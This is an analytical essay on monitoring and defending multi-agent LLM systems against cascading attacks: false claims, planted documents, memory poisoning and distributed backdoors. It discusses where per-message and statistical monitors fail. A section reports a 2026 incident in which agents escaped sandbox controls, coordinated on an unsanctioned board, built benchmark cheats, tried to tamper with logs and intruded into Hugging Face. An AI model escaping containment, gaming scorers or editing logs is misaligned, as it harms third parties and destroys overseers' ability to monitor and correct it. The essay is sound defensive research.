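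In the purchasing company, the researcher's note would contradict the account number on file if the layer had confirmed the old number. For a new supplier, there would be nothing to contradict, so the number would reach the executor with its "unverified" label, which the validator's message left out.

The researchers compared the layer with three other defences on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The AGrail guardrail checks each message as a whole, the control-flow guard checks which agent may act after which, and self-review has each agent reread its own output before sending it.

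| Defence | Share of runs with no infected result | Share with a usable and uninfected result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 |
| Control-flow guard | 0.76 | 0.16 | 13,323 |
| AGrail | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 |
| Claim tracing, Speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, Balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, Strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 |

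The rise from 0.32 to at least 0.89 is thus an improvement over self-review. In a related test with no defence, only 2.2% of runs ended without infection. The averages also include the bare claims, which agents often reject anyway. On just the claims with a cover story, self-review kept about 6% of runs clean and Speed mode kept about 86% clean. The layer's weakest result was 58.3%, on LangGraph in Speed mode.

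AGrail, a filter that must accept or reject each message whole, kept infection out of 79% of runs by replacing suspect messages with a placeholder, but only 11% of runs produced anything usable. Rejecting a message with nine true claims and one false one discards mostly useful work. Xie and colleagues' own layer splits messages into claims, and when they removed that step, the share of clean runs fell to 40%, with wide variation.

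When the checks could recognise a false claim but not block or return it, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, barely more than with no defence. Even when the layer can act, it apparently doesn't stop the spread completely. By the researchers' estimates of β and δ, a false claim would still grow in the protected systems, but much more slowly. In LangGraph, Speed cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents holding the claim at the end from 80% to 18%, though that share could be higher in longer runs.

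The layer also needs something to check claims against. The researchers built their own knowledge base for this, but a company that deals with unfamiliar suppliers may have nothing comparable. The researchers placed one false claim in each run and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence or who tamper with tools and long-term memory. The layer reads only messages sent between agents, so it could miss a claim that takes another route.

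### What each channel shows

In the purchasing company, the false account number does take other routes. Suppose that the company gives each channel its own monitor, and that the monitors don't share what they find. (In the scheme of Venkatesh and colleagues, the payment belongs to the tool channel, like the document.)

| Channel | What its monitor sees | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
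| Tool: the document | A supplier announces a new account | Whether anyone will pay before confirming it |
| Memory | The researcher files an account number, and the validator reads it | Where the number came from |
| Messages | The validator reports that the details match | That it compared the number with the researcher's note |
| Tool: the payment | A payment of normal size to the account on file | That the account on file is new and rests on one letter |
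| Execution | The validator finishes in two seconds | Which check it skipped |

A simple, sensible rule would hold any payment to an account whose details come only from an unconfirmed letter. None of the five monitors can apply it, because the monitor that checks the payment has no access to the letter, and the letter's monitor has no evidence that a payment will follow.

Channels are coupled when a write in one changes what an agent does in another. The researcher's note changes the validator's message, and the message changes the payment. This may happen within one turn, or many turns later if the company rarely orders from that supplier. Deleting the tampered document doesn't undo these effects, because the note remains in memory. Yang and colleagues observe that shared memory can preserve an attack after its source is gone, and that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

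To follow the coupling between agents, a monitor has to log reads as well as writes, because only the read shows that the validator relied on the number the researcher filed. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore record each memory event's operation, its content and a reference to the stored item. Their detector then estimates whether one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, compared with using only the second agent's own history.

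The detector also measures how evenly influence spreads over the four channels. The score, a normalised entropy, is 0 when one channel carries all the influence and 1 when all four carry equal shares. Two channels with equal shares give 0.5, where the detector starts to treat the spread as a warning sign. A legitimate purchase also runs through a document, a note, a message and a payment, so a wide spread doesn't prove an attack. The detector acts on it only when other signals show that influence is growing and the agents are becoming more tightly coupled.

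### How much the extra channels add

Venkatesh and colleagues ran their detector with some channels removed to find out how much each view contributes. The results are averages over both benchmarks and all four frameworks.

| Channels the detector reads | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 0.806 | 0.612 | 0.606 |
| Messages, memory and tools | 0.883 | 0.753 | 0.712 |
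| All four | 0.906 | 0.790 | 0.743 |

Memory and tools together raise the detection rate by 14 percentage points, and the execution channel adds almost 4 more. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the other channels can't fully replace the execution channel, and that a monitor restricted to messages can miss important signs.

But the detector still catches 61% of the attacks when it reads only messages, more than three quarters of what it catches when it reads all four channels. Presumably agents tell one another what they have read and done, so a tampered document or note affects their messages too.

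PromptArmor, the best of the four message filters, caught about a third of the attacks on AutoGen and LLM Debate. The restricted detector reads the same channel and catches far more. It looks at who sent each message, who received it and how the recipient then behaved, instead of scoring each message separately. The averages cover different sets of frameworks, so the gap is approximate. Still, connecting messages across agents seems to have improved detection at least as much as giving the detector three more channels did.

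That conclusion depends on the mix of attacks. Only about one in seven attack scenarios worked mainly through tools and memory. In a company where most attacks arrived through documents and stored notes, a monitor that read only messages might do much worse than 61%. The ablation also doesn't test memory alone or tools alone, and it adds the channels in only one order. If execution data had been added before memory and tools, it might have accounted for part of the improvement credited to them.

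Venkatesh and colleagues also mapped where influence flows during an attack and distinguished agents by their role in it. The origin is where the harmful material enters. A bridge carries it across a boundary, for example from one team of agents to another or from memory into messages. An amplifier is the agent whose output is reused by the most other agents. The remaining agents only receive the material. In the purchasing company, the researcher would be the origin and the validator would be the most likely bridge.

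The dominant channel differed by type of attack. When an attack shifted the meaning of the agents' communication, the influence ran mainly through messages at first and later spread into memory. Attacks through tools and memory were most visible in the tool and execution channels, around the bridge agents. When several agents failed together, all four channels became active within a few turns. A monitor limited to any one channel should therefore detect these joint failures most easily. A monitor that reads only messages would probably be worst at detecting attacks through tools.

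In all three groups, the origin became active first, then the bridge, then the amplifier, and the other agents last. In benign runs, activity stayed low and showed no such order. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a monitor could look for agents becoming active in this order instead of looking for suspicious text. But Venkatesh and colleagues present the pattern as a heat map and describe it in words, so it is hard to judge how often individual runs depart from it.

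All of this assumes that the operator can log every channel. The researchers expect that if a channel is missing, the detector's performance will drop towards that in the corresponding row of the table above. That is plausible if the operator knows about the channel but can't log it. An unknown channel may be worse, since nobody will think to compensate for it.

### An unsanctioned channel: the July 2026 intrusion

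In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used such a channel during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was the main driver, and the models ran with reduced safeguards.

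The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They describe a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) cite the investigation's figures in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

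According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on, within four hours. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. This also makes monitoring harder, because a trace is only useful if the agents can't edit it.

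Hugging Face studied the same events through activity on its own systems. Its post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) reported on in July, described agents looking through the company's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping out what it could do. The investigators at OpenAI could also study the board, and with that evidence the intrusion looked like part of a much larger joint effort.

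CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments.

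Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence of the attack. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, while OpenAI had the intruder's records. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, reports that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

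Safeguards were reduced and nobody acted on the warnings, so the late discovery may have had little to do with how harmless the messages looked. It therefore isn't proof that cascades are hard to detect. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement about something that didn't happen, and it has an interest in the answer. The board was also unsanctioned, so its existence was a warning to anyone who noticed it, whatever its messages contained.

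The independent investigation also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The version that Redwood Research (2026) published online under the report's title gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13. Both periods start well after May, when the behaviour first emerged.

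The incident matches Venkatesh and colleagues' definition in several respects. The agents shared messages and files over several days, which suggests persistence, and hundreds of them converged on the same target, which looks like synchronization. Their joint work on the cheats suggests they reused one another's results, which would be amplification. The incident fits OWASP's looser category of cascading failures more easily, because the linked agents clearly caused more harm than one agent's misstep would have.

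Wu and colleagues point out that the published reports don't establish the full causal chain, starting with how the agents came to be on the same board. The agents might have learned of it through another hidden channel, received the same inputs, or found it independently. Contact with the board also wasn't enough to make an agent join the attack, since about 500 of the agents on it didn't take part.

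Wu and colleagues tested two links of that chain in systems they could access. They examined 14 public set-ups for evaluating agents and found possible paths between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one widely used default configuration, they passed three newly generated markers from one run's environment to another's. A different set-up, with a separate network for each run, blocked a similar attempt. They told the receiving side where to look, so the test shows that a path existed but not that agents would have found it.

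Their other test examined how agents handle work they inherit. Across 20 scenarios, agents running on four model set-ups took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% when they took over a half-finished job that was already heading towards harm. The inherited-job rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly requested the same harmful result. This resembles the executor's trust in the validator's go-ahead, since an agent that might refuse a direct request often continues what looks like established work. But the researchers created the half-finished jobs artificially and didn't observe a chain in which one agent infected the next.

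Yang and colleagues describe how to settle whether contact between agents caused the harm, by removing the contact, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the harm persists. For the July incident, this would mean running the same models on the same evaluation without a board. If similar numbers of agents still broke into Hugging Face, the intrusion would be many separate failures by agents that happened to share a board, but if only a few did, it would be a cascade.

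## Can weak signs from many messages be added up?

Suppose the purchasing company logs every channel and runs a filter over everything its agents write. During an attack, many messages look slightly odd, but none enough to trigger an alarm. A monitor could add up the filter's oddness scores over the whole run. This works well if many messages carry a faint sign of the attack and their scores are otherwise independent, but badly if only a few messages carry a sign. It may recover very little of the evidence if that evidence lies in how the messages fit together.

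The percentages for the purchasing company are worked examples under stated assumptions, not measurements of a real filter.

### More messages, more false alarms

If a filter flags 1% of benign messages and its errors are independent, it passes every message in a benign run of 200 with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. It therefore raises at least one false alarm in 87% of such runs. To reduce that to 5%, the company has to raise the threshold until the filter flags about one benign message in 3,900. Faint signs of an attack will then rarely reach the threshold.

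Statisticians have long known that when many tests are run, some will be significant by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

The same thing happens to real monitors. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in how an LLM judge grades. A common rolling test, which rechecks the latest results without correcting for the repetition, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for repeated checking raised them on 3%.

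Hu and Wang extend their single-message bound to a monitor that flags a run as soon as any one piece triggers an alarm. If the attack has K pieces, the filter flags a share α of benign pieces, and each piece is within distance ε of ordinary traffic, then

detection rate ≤ K × (α + ε).

The company gets the Kα part only by accepting false alarms, and only Kε comes from evidence. For three pieces with ε = 0.03, and a threshold that falsely flags 5% of benign runs, the ceiling is about 14%. If the pieces are independent, adding up their scores can't exceed that ceiling, because the distance between two sets of independent pieces is at most the sum of the distances for each piece. With 100 pieces, the ceiling is above 100% and rules nothing out, so adding scores may help in a long run.

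### Adding scores instead of counting alarms

In a hypothetical case, the filter's scores for benign messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack messages score 0.3 higher on average, with the same spread, and all scores are independent. If the filter flags 5% of benign messages, its threshold is 1.64 and it catches 9% of attack messages.

Now suppose the attack affects all 100 messages in a run. If a single high score triggers an alarm, the threshold has to be 3.28 to keep false alarms to 5% of benign runs. Each attack message has a 0.14% chance of exceeding that threshold, compared with 0.05% for a benign one, so the monitor catches 13% of attacks.

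Summing the scores catches 91% of attack runs. The sum averages 0 for a benign run and 30 for an attack run. The benign sum has a standard deviation of only 10, because independent ups and downs partly cancel, so the threshold is about 16. Over n messages, the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of n.

This arithmetic is standard in industrial quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey methods for noticing that a stream of data has changed. The Shewhart chart compares each new observation with a limit, much as a message filter does, and they note that it loses information because it ignores past observations. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead:

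Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)).

Here Xₙ is the latest score and ℓ(Xₙ) is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that score is after the change than before it. For a shift of 0.3, ℓ(x) = 0.3x − 0.045, which averages −0.045 on benign messages and +0.045 on attack messages. Since the total can't fall below zero, it stays near zero until the attack starts and then climbs. Without that limit, the total would drift further below zero during a long quiet period, and the attack would have to reverse that drop before it could be detected.

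In the survey's example, the average rises by 0.1 after observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations later. A lower threshold would have detected the change sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

The survey also shows that when false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below |log α| / D, where α is now the rate of false alarms per observation and D measures how much evidence of the change an average observation provides. For a shift of 0.3, D is 0.045. If the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 messages, the limit is about 150 messages, and an order may go from letter to payment in far fewer.

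*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors on a smaller scale, within a single piece of generated text. At the same false-alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence, took 11 to 13 tokens to detect that a model had begun to make things up, counting only the cases it caught. A baseline that scored one token at a time took 31. The detectors may also have differed in how well they scored each token, so the running total may not account for the whole gain.

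### When only a few messages carry the sign

The 91% detection rate depends on every message carrying the shift. If only 10 of the 100 do, the sum catches 9%, no better than a filter that checks a single attack message, because the other 90 add only noise. Adding just the 10 shifted messages would catch 24%, but the monitor would first have to identify them.

A few strong signs call for the opposite rule. In each case here, the threshold disturbs 5% of benign runs:

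| Effect of the attack on 100 messages | Alarm if any score is high | Alarm if the sum is high |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all 100 scores by 0.3 | 13% | 91% |
| Raises 10 scores by 0.3 | 6% | 9% |
| Raises one score by 3 | 42% | 9% |

The sum responds only to the total shift, which is 3 in both lower rows. The highest score works better when that shift is concentrated in one message.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, showed that when the number of observations is large, a pooled test based on a sum of squares is essentially optimal if the number carrying a signal is at least about the square root of the total. Testing only the highest score is optimal if that number is no more than about the fourth root. For 10,000 messages, this favors pooling when about 100 or more are affected and using the maximum when about 10 or fewer are, while both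 methods can fail in between.

Donoho and Jin studied a method for that gap, which Tukey called higher criticism. It counts how many of n scores are significant at some level α and compares their share with the share expected by chance:

√n × (share significant − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Tukey suggested treating a value of 2 or more as a sign that some of the effects are real. The young psychologist's 11 significant results out of 250 give −0.4. Donoho and Jin take the largest value over a range of significance levels, so the user doesn't need to know in advance how many messages the attack affects or how strongly.

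Donoho and Jin proved that, for very large n, higher criticism works wherever any method can. By their formulas, if 40 messages out of 10,000 carry the sign, higher criticism can detect a shift of about 1.4, while a test using only the highest score requires about 1.6. Every method fails below 1.4, so higher criticism would add only the attacks with shifts between about 1.4 and 1.6. An attack that raised 40 scores by 0.3 would be far too weak to detect.

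### When the messages depend on one another

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a multi-agent system. Agents reuse one another's wording, and an honest order that involves a change of bank may raise the suspicion score of every message about it. These shared variations don't cancel out when the scores are added.

Suppose any two scores in a run have a correlation of only 0.1. The 100 messages then provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and summing their scores catches 23% of attacks instead of 91%. Even an unlimited number of messages would raise the detection rate only to 24%. If the company doesn't know about the correlation and keeps the old threshold, it disturbs 31% of benign runs instead of 5%.

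The range of the dependence also matters. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that short-range dependence has little effect on higher criticism. Under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as though the data consisted of a few very large blocks, with only one observation kept from each. They found that methods based on differences between observations can outperform it in that case.

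Comparing messages within a run removes whatever they share, including the effect of the attack if it raised every score by the same amount. It is better to know what ordinary work looks like and subtract that. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tracks how an agent's internal state moves with each new input and adds up the movements in a direction associated with attacks. Removing only the average benign movement gave an AUROC of 0.750, and removing one more pattern of ordinary variation raised it to 0.912. The patterns removed reflect normal tool use, such as the difference between a tool's response and a user's message, and would otherwise build up in the total along with the attack's effect.

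In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that monitoring should treat LLM interactions as a dependent process from the start. Each prompt may depend on earlier answers, so the usual assumption that observations are interchangeable is hard to justify.

A monitor can limit false alarms even when messages aren't independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) that, after each step, divides the probability of the whole sequence of scores in failed runs by its probability in successful runs. If the alarm sounds when this ratio reaches 20, it will interrupt at most 5% of successful runs, however often the monitor checks. The guarantee requires the true probabilities and weakens when the operator estimates them from a sample. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under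 Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for unsafe events, provided that, whatever has happened before, the chance of one in an unattacked system never exceeds a known level. Neither method can restore the information lost when messages repeat one another.

### Adding up scores from a real detector

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested the idea on recorded runs of single agents that use tools. A monitor scored each event, such as a message or a tool output, with a fixed detector. It then added up the scores with a CUSUM, a running total that subtracted a typical benign score, about 0.43, from each one. The attacks spread weak instructions over a run so that each stayed below the detector's alarm threshold of 0.50. An instruction therefore had to score between roughly 0.43 and 0.50 to add to the total without triggering an alarm by itself.

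Some instructions fell in that band in attacks that led the agent to send a code repository to an outsider. Corll measured how much the planted text raised the total, compared with harmless text added in the same way. The increase separated attacks from harmless additions with an AUROC of 0.708. Using the increase in the highest score instead gave an AUROC of 0.417, so the gain came from accumulation rather than from one conspicuous event.

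With a broader set of actions, such as file downloads, the AUROC fell to 0.167. The detector gave nearly every action a score of about 0.42, whether or not it was part of an attack. In all three attack runs that stayed below the threshold, the planted instructions added nothing to the total. Adjusting the amount subtracted did not fix this. Corll concludes that accumulation can only amplify differences already present in the detector's scores.

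The positive result is fragile because it rests on four attack runs, from three tasks, and six harmless comparisons. Corll warns that rerunning the same tasks with more models would add runs but little independent evidence.

### Evidence that no single message contains

Adding up scores sometimes doesn't help because the scores of individual messages don't differ between benign and attacked runs. Suppose the researcher and the validator each end a message with either "confirmed" or "verified", and each uses both words equally often, with or without an attack. In benign runs they choose independently, so the words match half the time. Under attack, the validator copies from the researcher's note instead of checking, so the words always match.

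Both words are equally common in attack and benign runs, so a single message contains no evidence, and ε in the single-message bound is exactly 0. But five pairs in a row would match by chance in only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of benign runs. A monitor that flags a run when all five pairs match therefore catches every attack, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

Adding up separate scores recovers little of this. If "confirmed" counts as one point and "verified" as none, the ten messages total five points on average, with or without an attack. Matching word choices across messages only makes the total vary more. A monitor that flags totals of eight or more catches 19% of attacks and wrongly flags 5.5% of benign runs.

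The effect is familiar in machine learning. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates how a variable that is useless by itself can be useful together with others.

A monitor that doesn't know which relation matters again faces the problem of many tests. If it checked 100 independent relations of this kind, at least one would match five times out of five in 96% of benign runs. Requiring eleven matches out of eleven brings that below 5%. A long list of candidates therefore requires only a few more observations, as long as the right relation is on the list.

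*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested LLM monitors on agent sessions built so that no single session contained evidence either way. The monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing, whether a session had 2 turns or 64. They did better when shown two sessions at once and given the rule for comparing them. Even then, two of the seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

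### What wider views recovered from distributed backdoors

In Hu and Wang's experiments, too, giving the detector more text helped far less than changing how the text was assessed. On AgentDojo, the trained detector still had an AUROC of about 0.50 when it read the individually benign pieces joined end to end. Scoring whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into one object gave an AUROC of 1.000. Honest agents also write parts that belong together, such as the chapters of a report, so the perfect score against AgentDojo's tool outputs may not hold in every workplace.

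Hu and Wang then gave monitors wider views of 50 locally benign attacks by agents running on Qwen2.5-14B. They aimed for a 5% false alarm rate. Flagging at random at that rate would have blocked two or three of the 50 attacks.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0 |
| All pieces, as written | 0 |
| All pieces, after trying common decoders | 0 |
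| All pieces, plus an LLM's guesses at what they form | 6 |
| The full trace, with a trained injection detector | 10 |
| The joined and decoded program | 50 |

The monitor that read all the pieces as written was checking for code, but the pieces didn't look like code until decoded. It also blocked nothing on three other models. The LLM flagged 76% of the attack runs as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the benign ones. When it tried to reconstruct the hidden program, it produced code-like guesses for benign runs too, and one of those scored higher than any guess for an attack.

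The monitor that blocked all 50 knew the family of encodings in advance, so Hu and Wang present it as a measure of what can be recovered, not as a defence a company could install. They repeated the comparison with a second published attack, and again only the monitor with the decoded view blocked anything.

Another monitor needed neither the encoding nor any examples of attacks. It learned what the joined output of benign runs looks like and flagged departures from it, reaching an average AUROC of 0.874. It relied mostly on a measure of how much of the text looked like code, and without that measure the AUROC fell to 0.465. But this was the test with readable code in every piece, where a simple probe of single pieces scored 1.000, so the 0.874 doesn't prove that the pieces had to be joined. The monitor was also better at ranking runs than at raising alarms, catching only 25% of the attacks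 at a 5% false alarm rate.

A monitor that looks for code also performs poorly where code is normal. When the benign runs included programming work, the AUROC fell to 0.090, because the benign code looked more like code than the scattered pieces of the attack did. To catch 95% of the attacks, the monitor would have had to flag 96% of the benign runs. Decoding the pieces and checking what the program did restored perfect separation.

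A strict version of the monitor scored 0.406 on a harmful instruction written in plain language, against 0.956 on a comparable attack made of code. The test used only one instruction, but the reason for the failure is general, because the monitor measures code and an ordinary sentence contains none. Hu and Wang suggest that detecting other kinds of harm may require a monitor to represent plans, beliefs, permissions or commitments.

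### More messages or a different view?

An operator can estimate whether longer records would help by measuring how far attack messages score above benign ones. Under the same model of normal, independent scores, catching 90% of attacks at 5% false alarms takes about 8.6/δ² affected messages, where δ is the average shift in standard deviations. That is 95 messages for a shift of 0.3, about 860 for 0.1 and 9,500 for 0.03. If the shift is zero, no number of messages is enough. Catching a three-piece attack at the same rates would require a shift of 1.7 per piece, so weak signs would not be enough.

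More data helps detect a long cascade that leaves a small, steady trace in many messages. The company needs to measure something else to detect short attacks, or attacks whose messages score like ordinary ones. Against the patient attacker, adding up the euros paid to each supplier works far better than adding up suspicion scores, but only if honest suppliers rarely receive €12,000 without approval.

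For the false bank account, the company could count independent sources, and the count would stay at one however many messages repeated the number.

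## What changes when an attack takes one turn or many?

Adding up weak signs takes time, and an attack may be over too quickly for that. If the purchasing company pays in the same turn in which its agents read the tampered document, a monitor that checks once per turn first checks after the money has gone. If the false note instead stays in memory from March to June, the monitor has three months to detect it, but nothing looks wrong during that time.

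Venkatesh and colleagues call single-turn cascades abrupt and multi-turn cascades gradual. In an abrupt cascade, agents reinforce one another so strongly that the whole system becomes coupled within one turn. In a gradual cascade, influence builds up through reused notes, tool outputs and a slow drift in what the agents mean.

A monitor has little to compare when a cascade is abrupt. In the experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues, successful and failed attacks looked almost the same before the injection. They differed in how the system responded afterwards. When an attack failed, the system recovered from the disturbance within a few turns. An alarm in the first turn may therefore stop a disturbance that would have died out by itself, but waiting is dangerous if the disturbance persists.

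A gradual cascade produces plenty of data, but a monitor may miss it by comparing the wrong points in time. Suppose a front company's share of the purchasing budget rises by one percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week with the one before never finds a change of more than one point, although the share grows by 26 points in half a year. Because the baseline moves every week, it comes to include the effects of the attack. A fixed baseline from January would reveal the change, but it would also trigger an alarm whenever the buyer had a legitimate reason to change suppliers.

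### Rounds, steps and seconds

How fast an attack seems depends on what a study counts. Venkatesh and colleagues count turns, and their detector averages everything one agent sends another over the same channel during a turn, so a quick exchange within a turn leaves only a single average.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues count steps instead. A step is one agent's thought, its action and the observation it gets back. Their system has a manager agent and three helpers that work at the same time, so twelve steps could pass in about four rounds. A twelve-step warning in one study may therefore be shorter than a five-turn warning in another.

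Delays are easier to compare in seconds than in turns. In tests by Venkatesh and colleagues, an average turn during a successful attack took about 19 seconds on one benchmark and 30 on the other, so five turns would take roughly 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. A person could hardly read the alarm, understand it and intervene in that time, so the response would have to be automatic. For an operator, an even better measure might be the number of irreversible actions, such as payments, that agents can take before the alarm.

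### Reading further back

A monitor can prepare for slow attacks by reading more of the past. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this with LLM judges, which are language models asked to decide whether what they read is harmful. One judge read a single turn at a time. Two others read a sliding window of five or ten turns, and the last one read the full trace after the run had ended. These are the results on AutoGen:

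| What the judge reads | Detection at 5% false alarms | Early detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.412 | 0.215 | 0.694 |
| Five turns | 0.528 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Ten turns | 0.612 | 0.441 | 0.763 |
| Full trace | 0.713 | – | 0.811 |

Of the 558 attacks, the judge given the full trace caught about 168 more than the judge given a single turn, but it still missed about 160. It has no early detection rate because its verdict comes after the run, when it can help with an investigation but can't prevent a payment.

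Venkatesh and colleagues describe the choice of window as a trade-off, in which narrow windows miss slow cascades and wide windows respond late to fast ones. Their figures support the first half but do not clearly support the second, because the early detection rate also rises with the window, from 0.215 to 0.441. A judge that had to wait for ten new turns after an injection could never flag it within five, so the ten-turn judge presumably reads whatever has happened so far, up to ten turns. In that case the wider window would not delay detection. It may even speed it up, since the judge can compare the turns after the injection with those before.

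PromptArmor, the best of the message filters, caught fewer attacks on AutoGen than the single-turn judge overall (0.361 against 0.412) but more of them early (0.251 against 0.215). The early difference is small. One guess is that a filter for planted instructions has its best chance of catching one when it arrives, while a judge of harm can't detect an attack until some harm is visible.

### Waiting for confirmation

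The loss of speed appears when a monitor waits before it raises the alarm. Venkatesh and colleagues varied how long their own detector waits to see whether a suspicious pattern persists. The averages cover both benchmarks and all four frameworks:

| Turns in the confirmation period | Detection at 5% false alarms | Early detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.773 | 0.654 |

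Lengthening the period from three turns to ten raises detection by 3 percentage points but lowers early detection by almost 7. Most of the gain comes from the first two extra turns. The full detector adjusts the period to how tightly the agents are coupled and beats all three fixed settings on both measures, scoring 0.790 for detection and 0.743 for early detection.

The detector in the bottom row needs ten turns to confirm an attack, so its alarms within the first five presumably came from a separate rule that skips the wait when the signs are strong enough at once. If so, the detector treated about two thirds of the attacks as single-turn cascades, and the benchmarks contain few slow ones. The judges' results might then understate the value of a long window for a company whose attackers work slowly.

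### A note that lies unused

No window is long enough for every attack. If the researcher files the false account number on turn 3 and the executor pays on turn 40, a ten-turn window at the time of payment covers only turns 31 to 40. It leaves out the document with the false number, so a better judge wouldn't help. A judge given the full trace would have both events only if they belong to the same run. When the company treats each order as a separate run, the June trace doesn't contain the tampered document. Wu and colleagues point out that lasting shared objects can connect runs that never overlap in time.

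A record of where each note came from would work better than a longer window. When the validator reads the old note in June, a log of reads and writes like the one Venkatesh and colleagues keep can show the researcher's influence in that turn, however long ago the researcher wrote the note. The monitor's window doesn't need to reach back to March, but the note must keep its reference to the source, which summarizing or copying can easily remove.

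It is unclear whether this works when a note lies unused for months, because the published plots cover only the ten turns after the injection.

### How far a cascade gets before the alarm

The early detection rate counts alarms within five turns, but an attack can reach every agent in a small system before then. Suppose an attack reaches one agent in a system of eight, and the number of affected agents doubles each turn. All eight are affected after three turns. An alarm on turn 5 would come two turns later and still count as early detection. In a system of 1,000 agents, the same alarm would come when 32 are affected, and the operator could still save most of the system.

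Doubling is an assumption, but the rates that Xie and colleagues estimated from groups of five agents imply a similarly fast spread. If one agent starts with a false claim and all five read one another, their formula predicts that an average of 2.5 agents hold the claim after one turn, 3.9 after two and 4.6 after three. By the fifth turn, almost every agent holds it, so stopping the spread then would protect very few.

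Good detectors confirm a cascade in fewer than five turns. For the successful cascades that Venkatesh and colleagues analysed, the average delay between onset and confirmation ranged from about 1.5 turns on AutoGen to 2.7 on LLM Debate. By then, three or four agents in the five-agent example would hold the claim. The comparison is rough because the two studies define turns differently and the first signs of a cascade may appear some time after the injection. It still suggests that operators of small, tightly connected groups will clean up after cascades more often than they prevent them.

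Wu and colleagues offer a way to work out how fast is fast enough. In their epidemic account, an agent session (one agent's run with its own context) can be susceptible, exposed to an unsafe plan, infected or recovered. An infected session acts on the plan and can pass it on. In the simplest case, where all sessions are alike, the average number of new infections that one infected session causes is

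R₀ = λ × q / γ.

Here λ (lambda) is the number of times per turn that an infected session passes its state to another, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the plan. Infected sessions recover at rate γ (gamma), so they stay infected for 1/γ turns on average. If R₀ is below 1, each infection causes less than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R₀) sessions. If R₀ is above 1, the outbreak may spread through much of the system.

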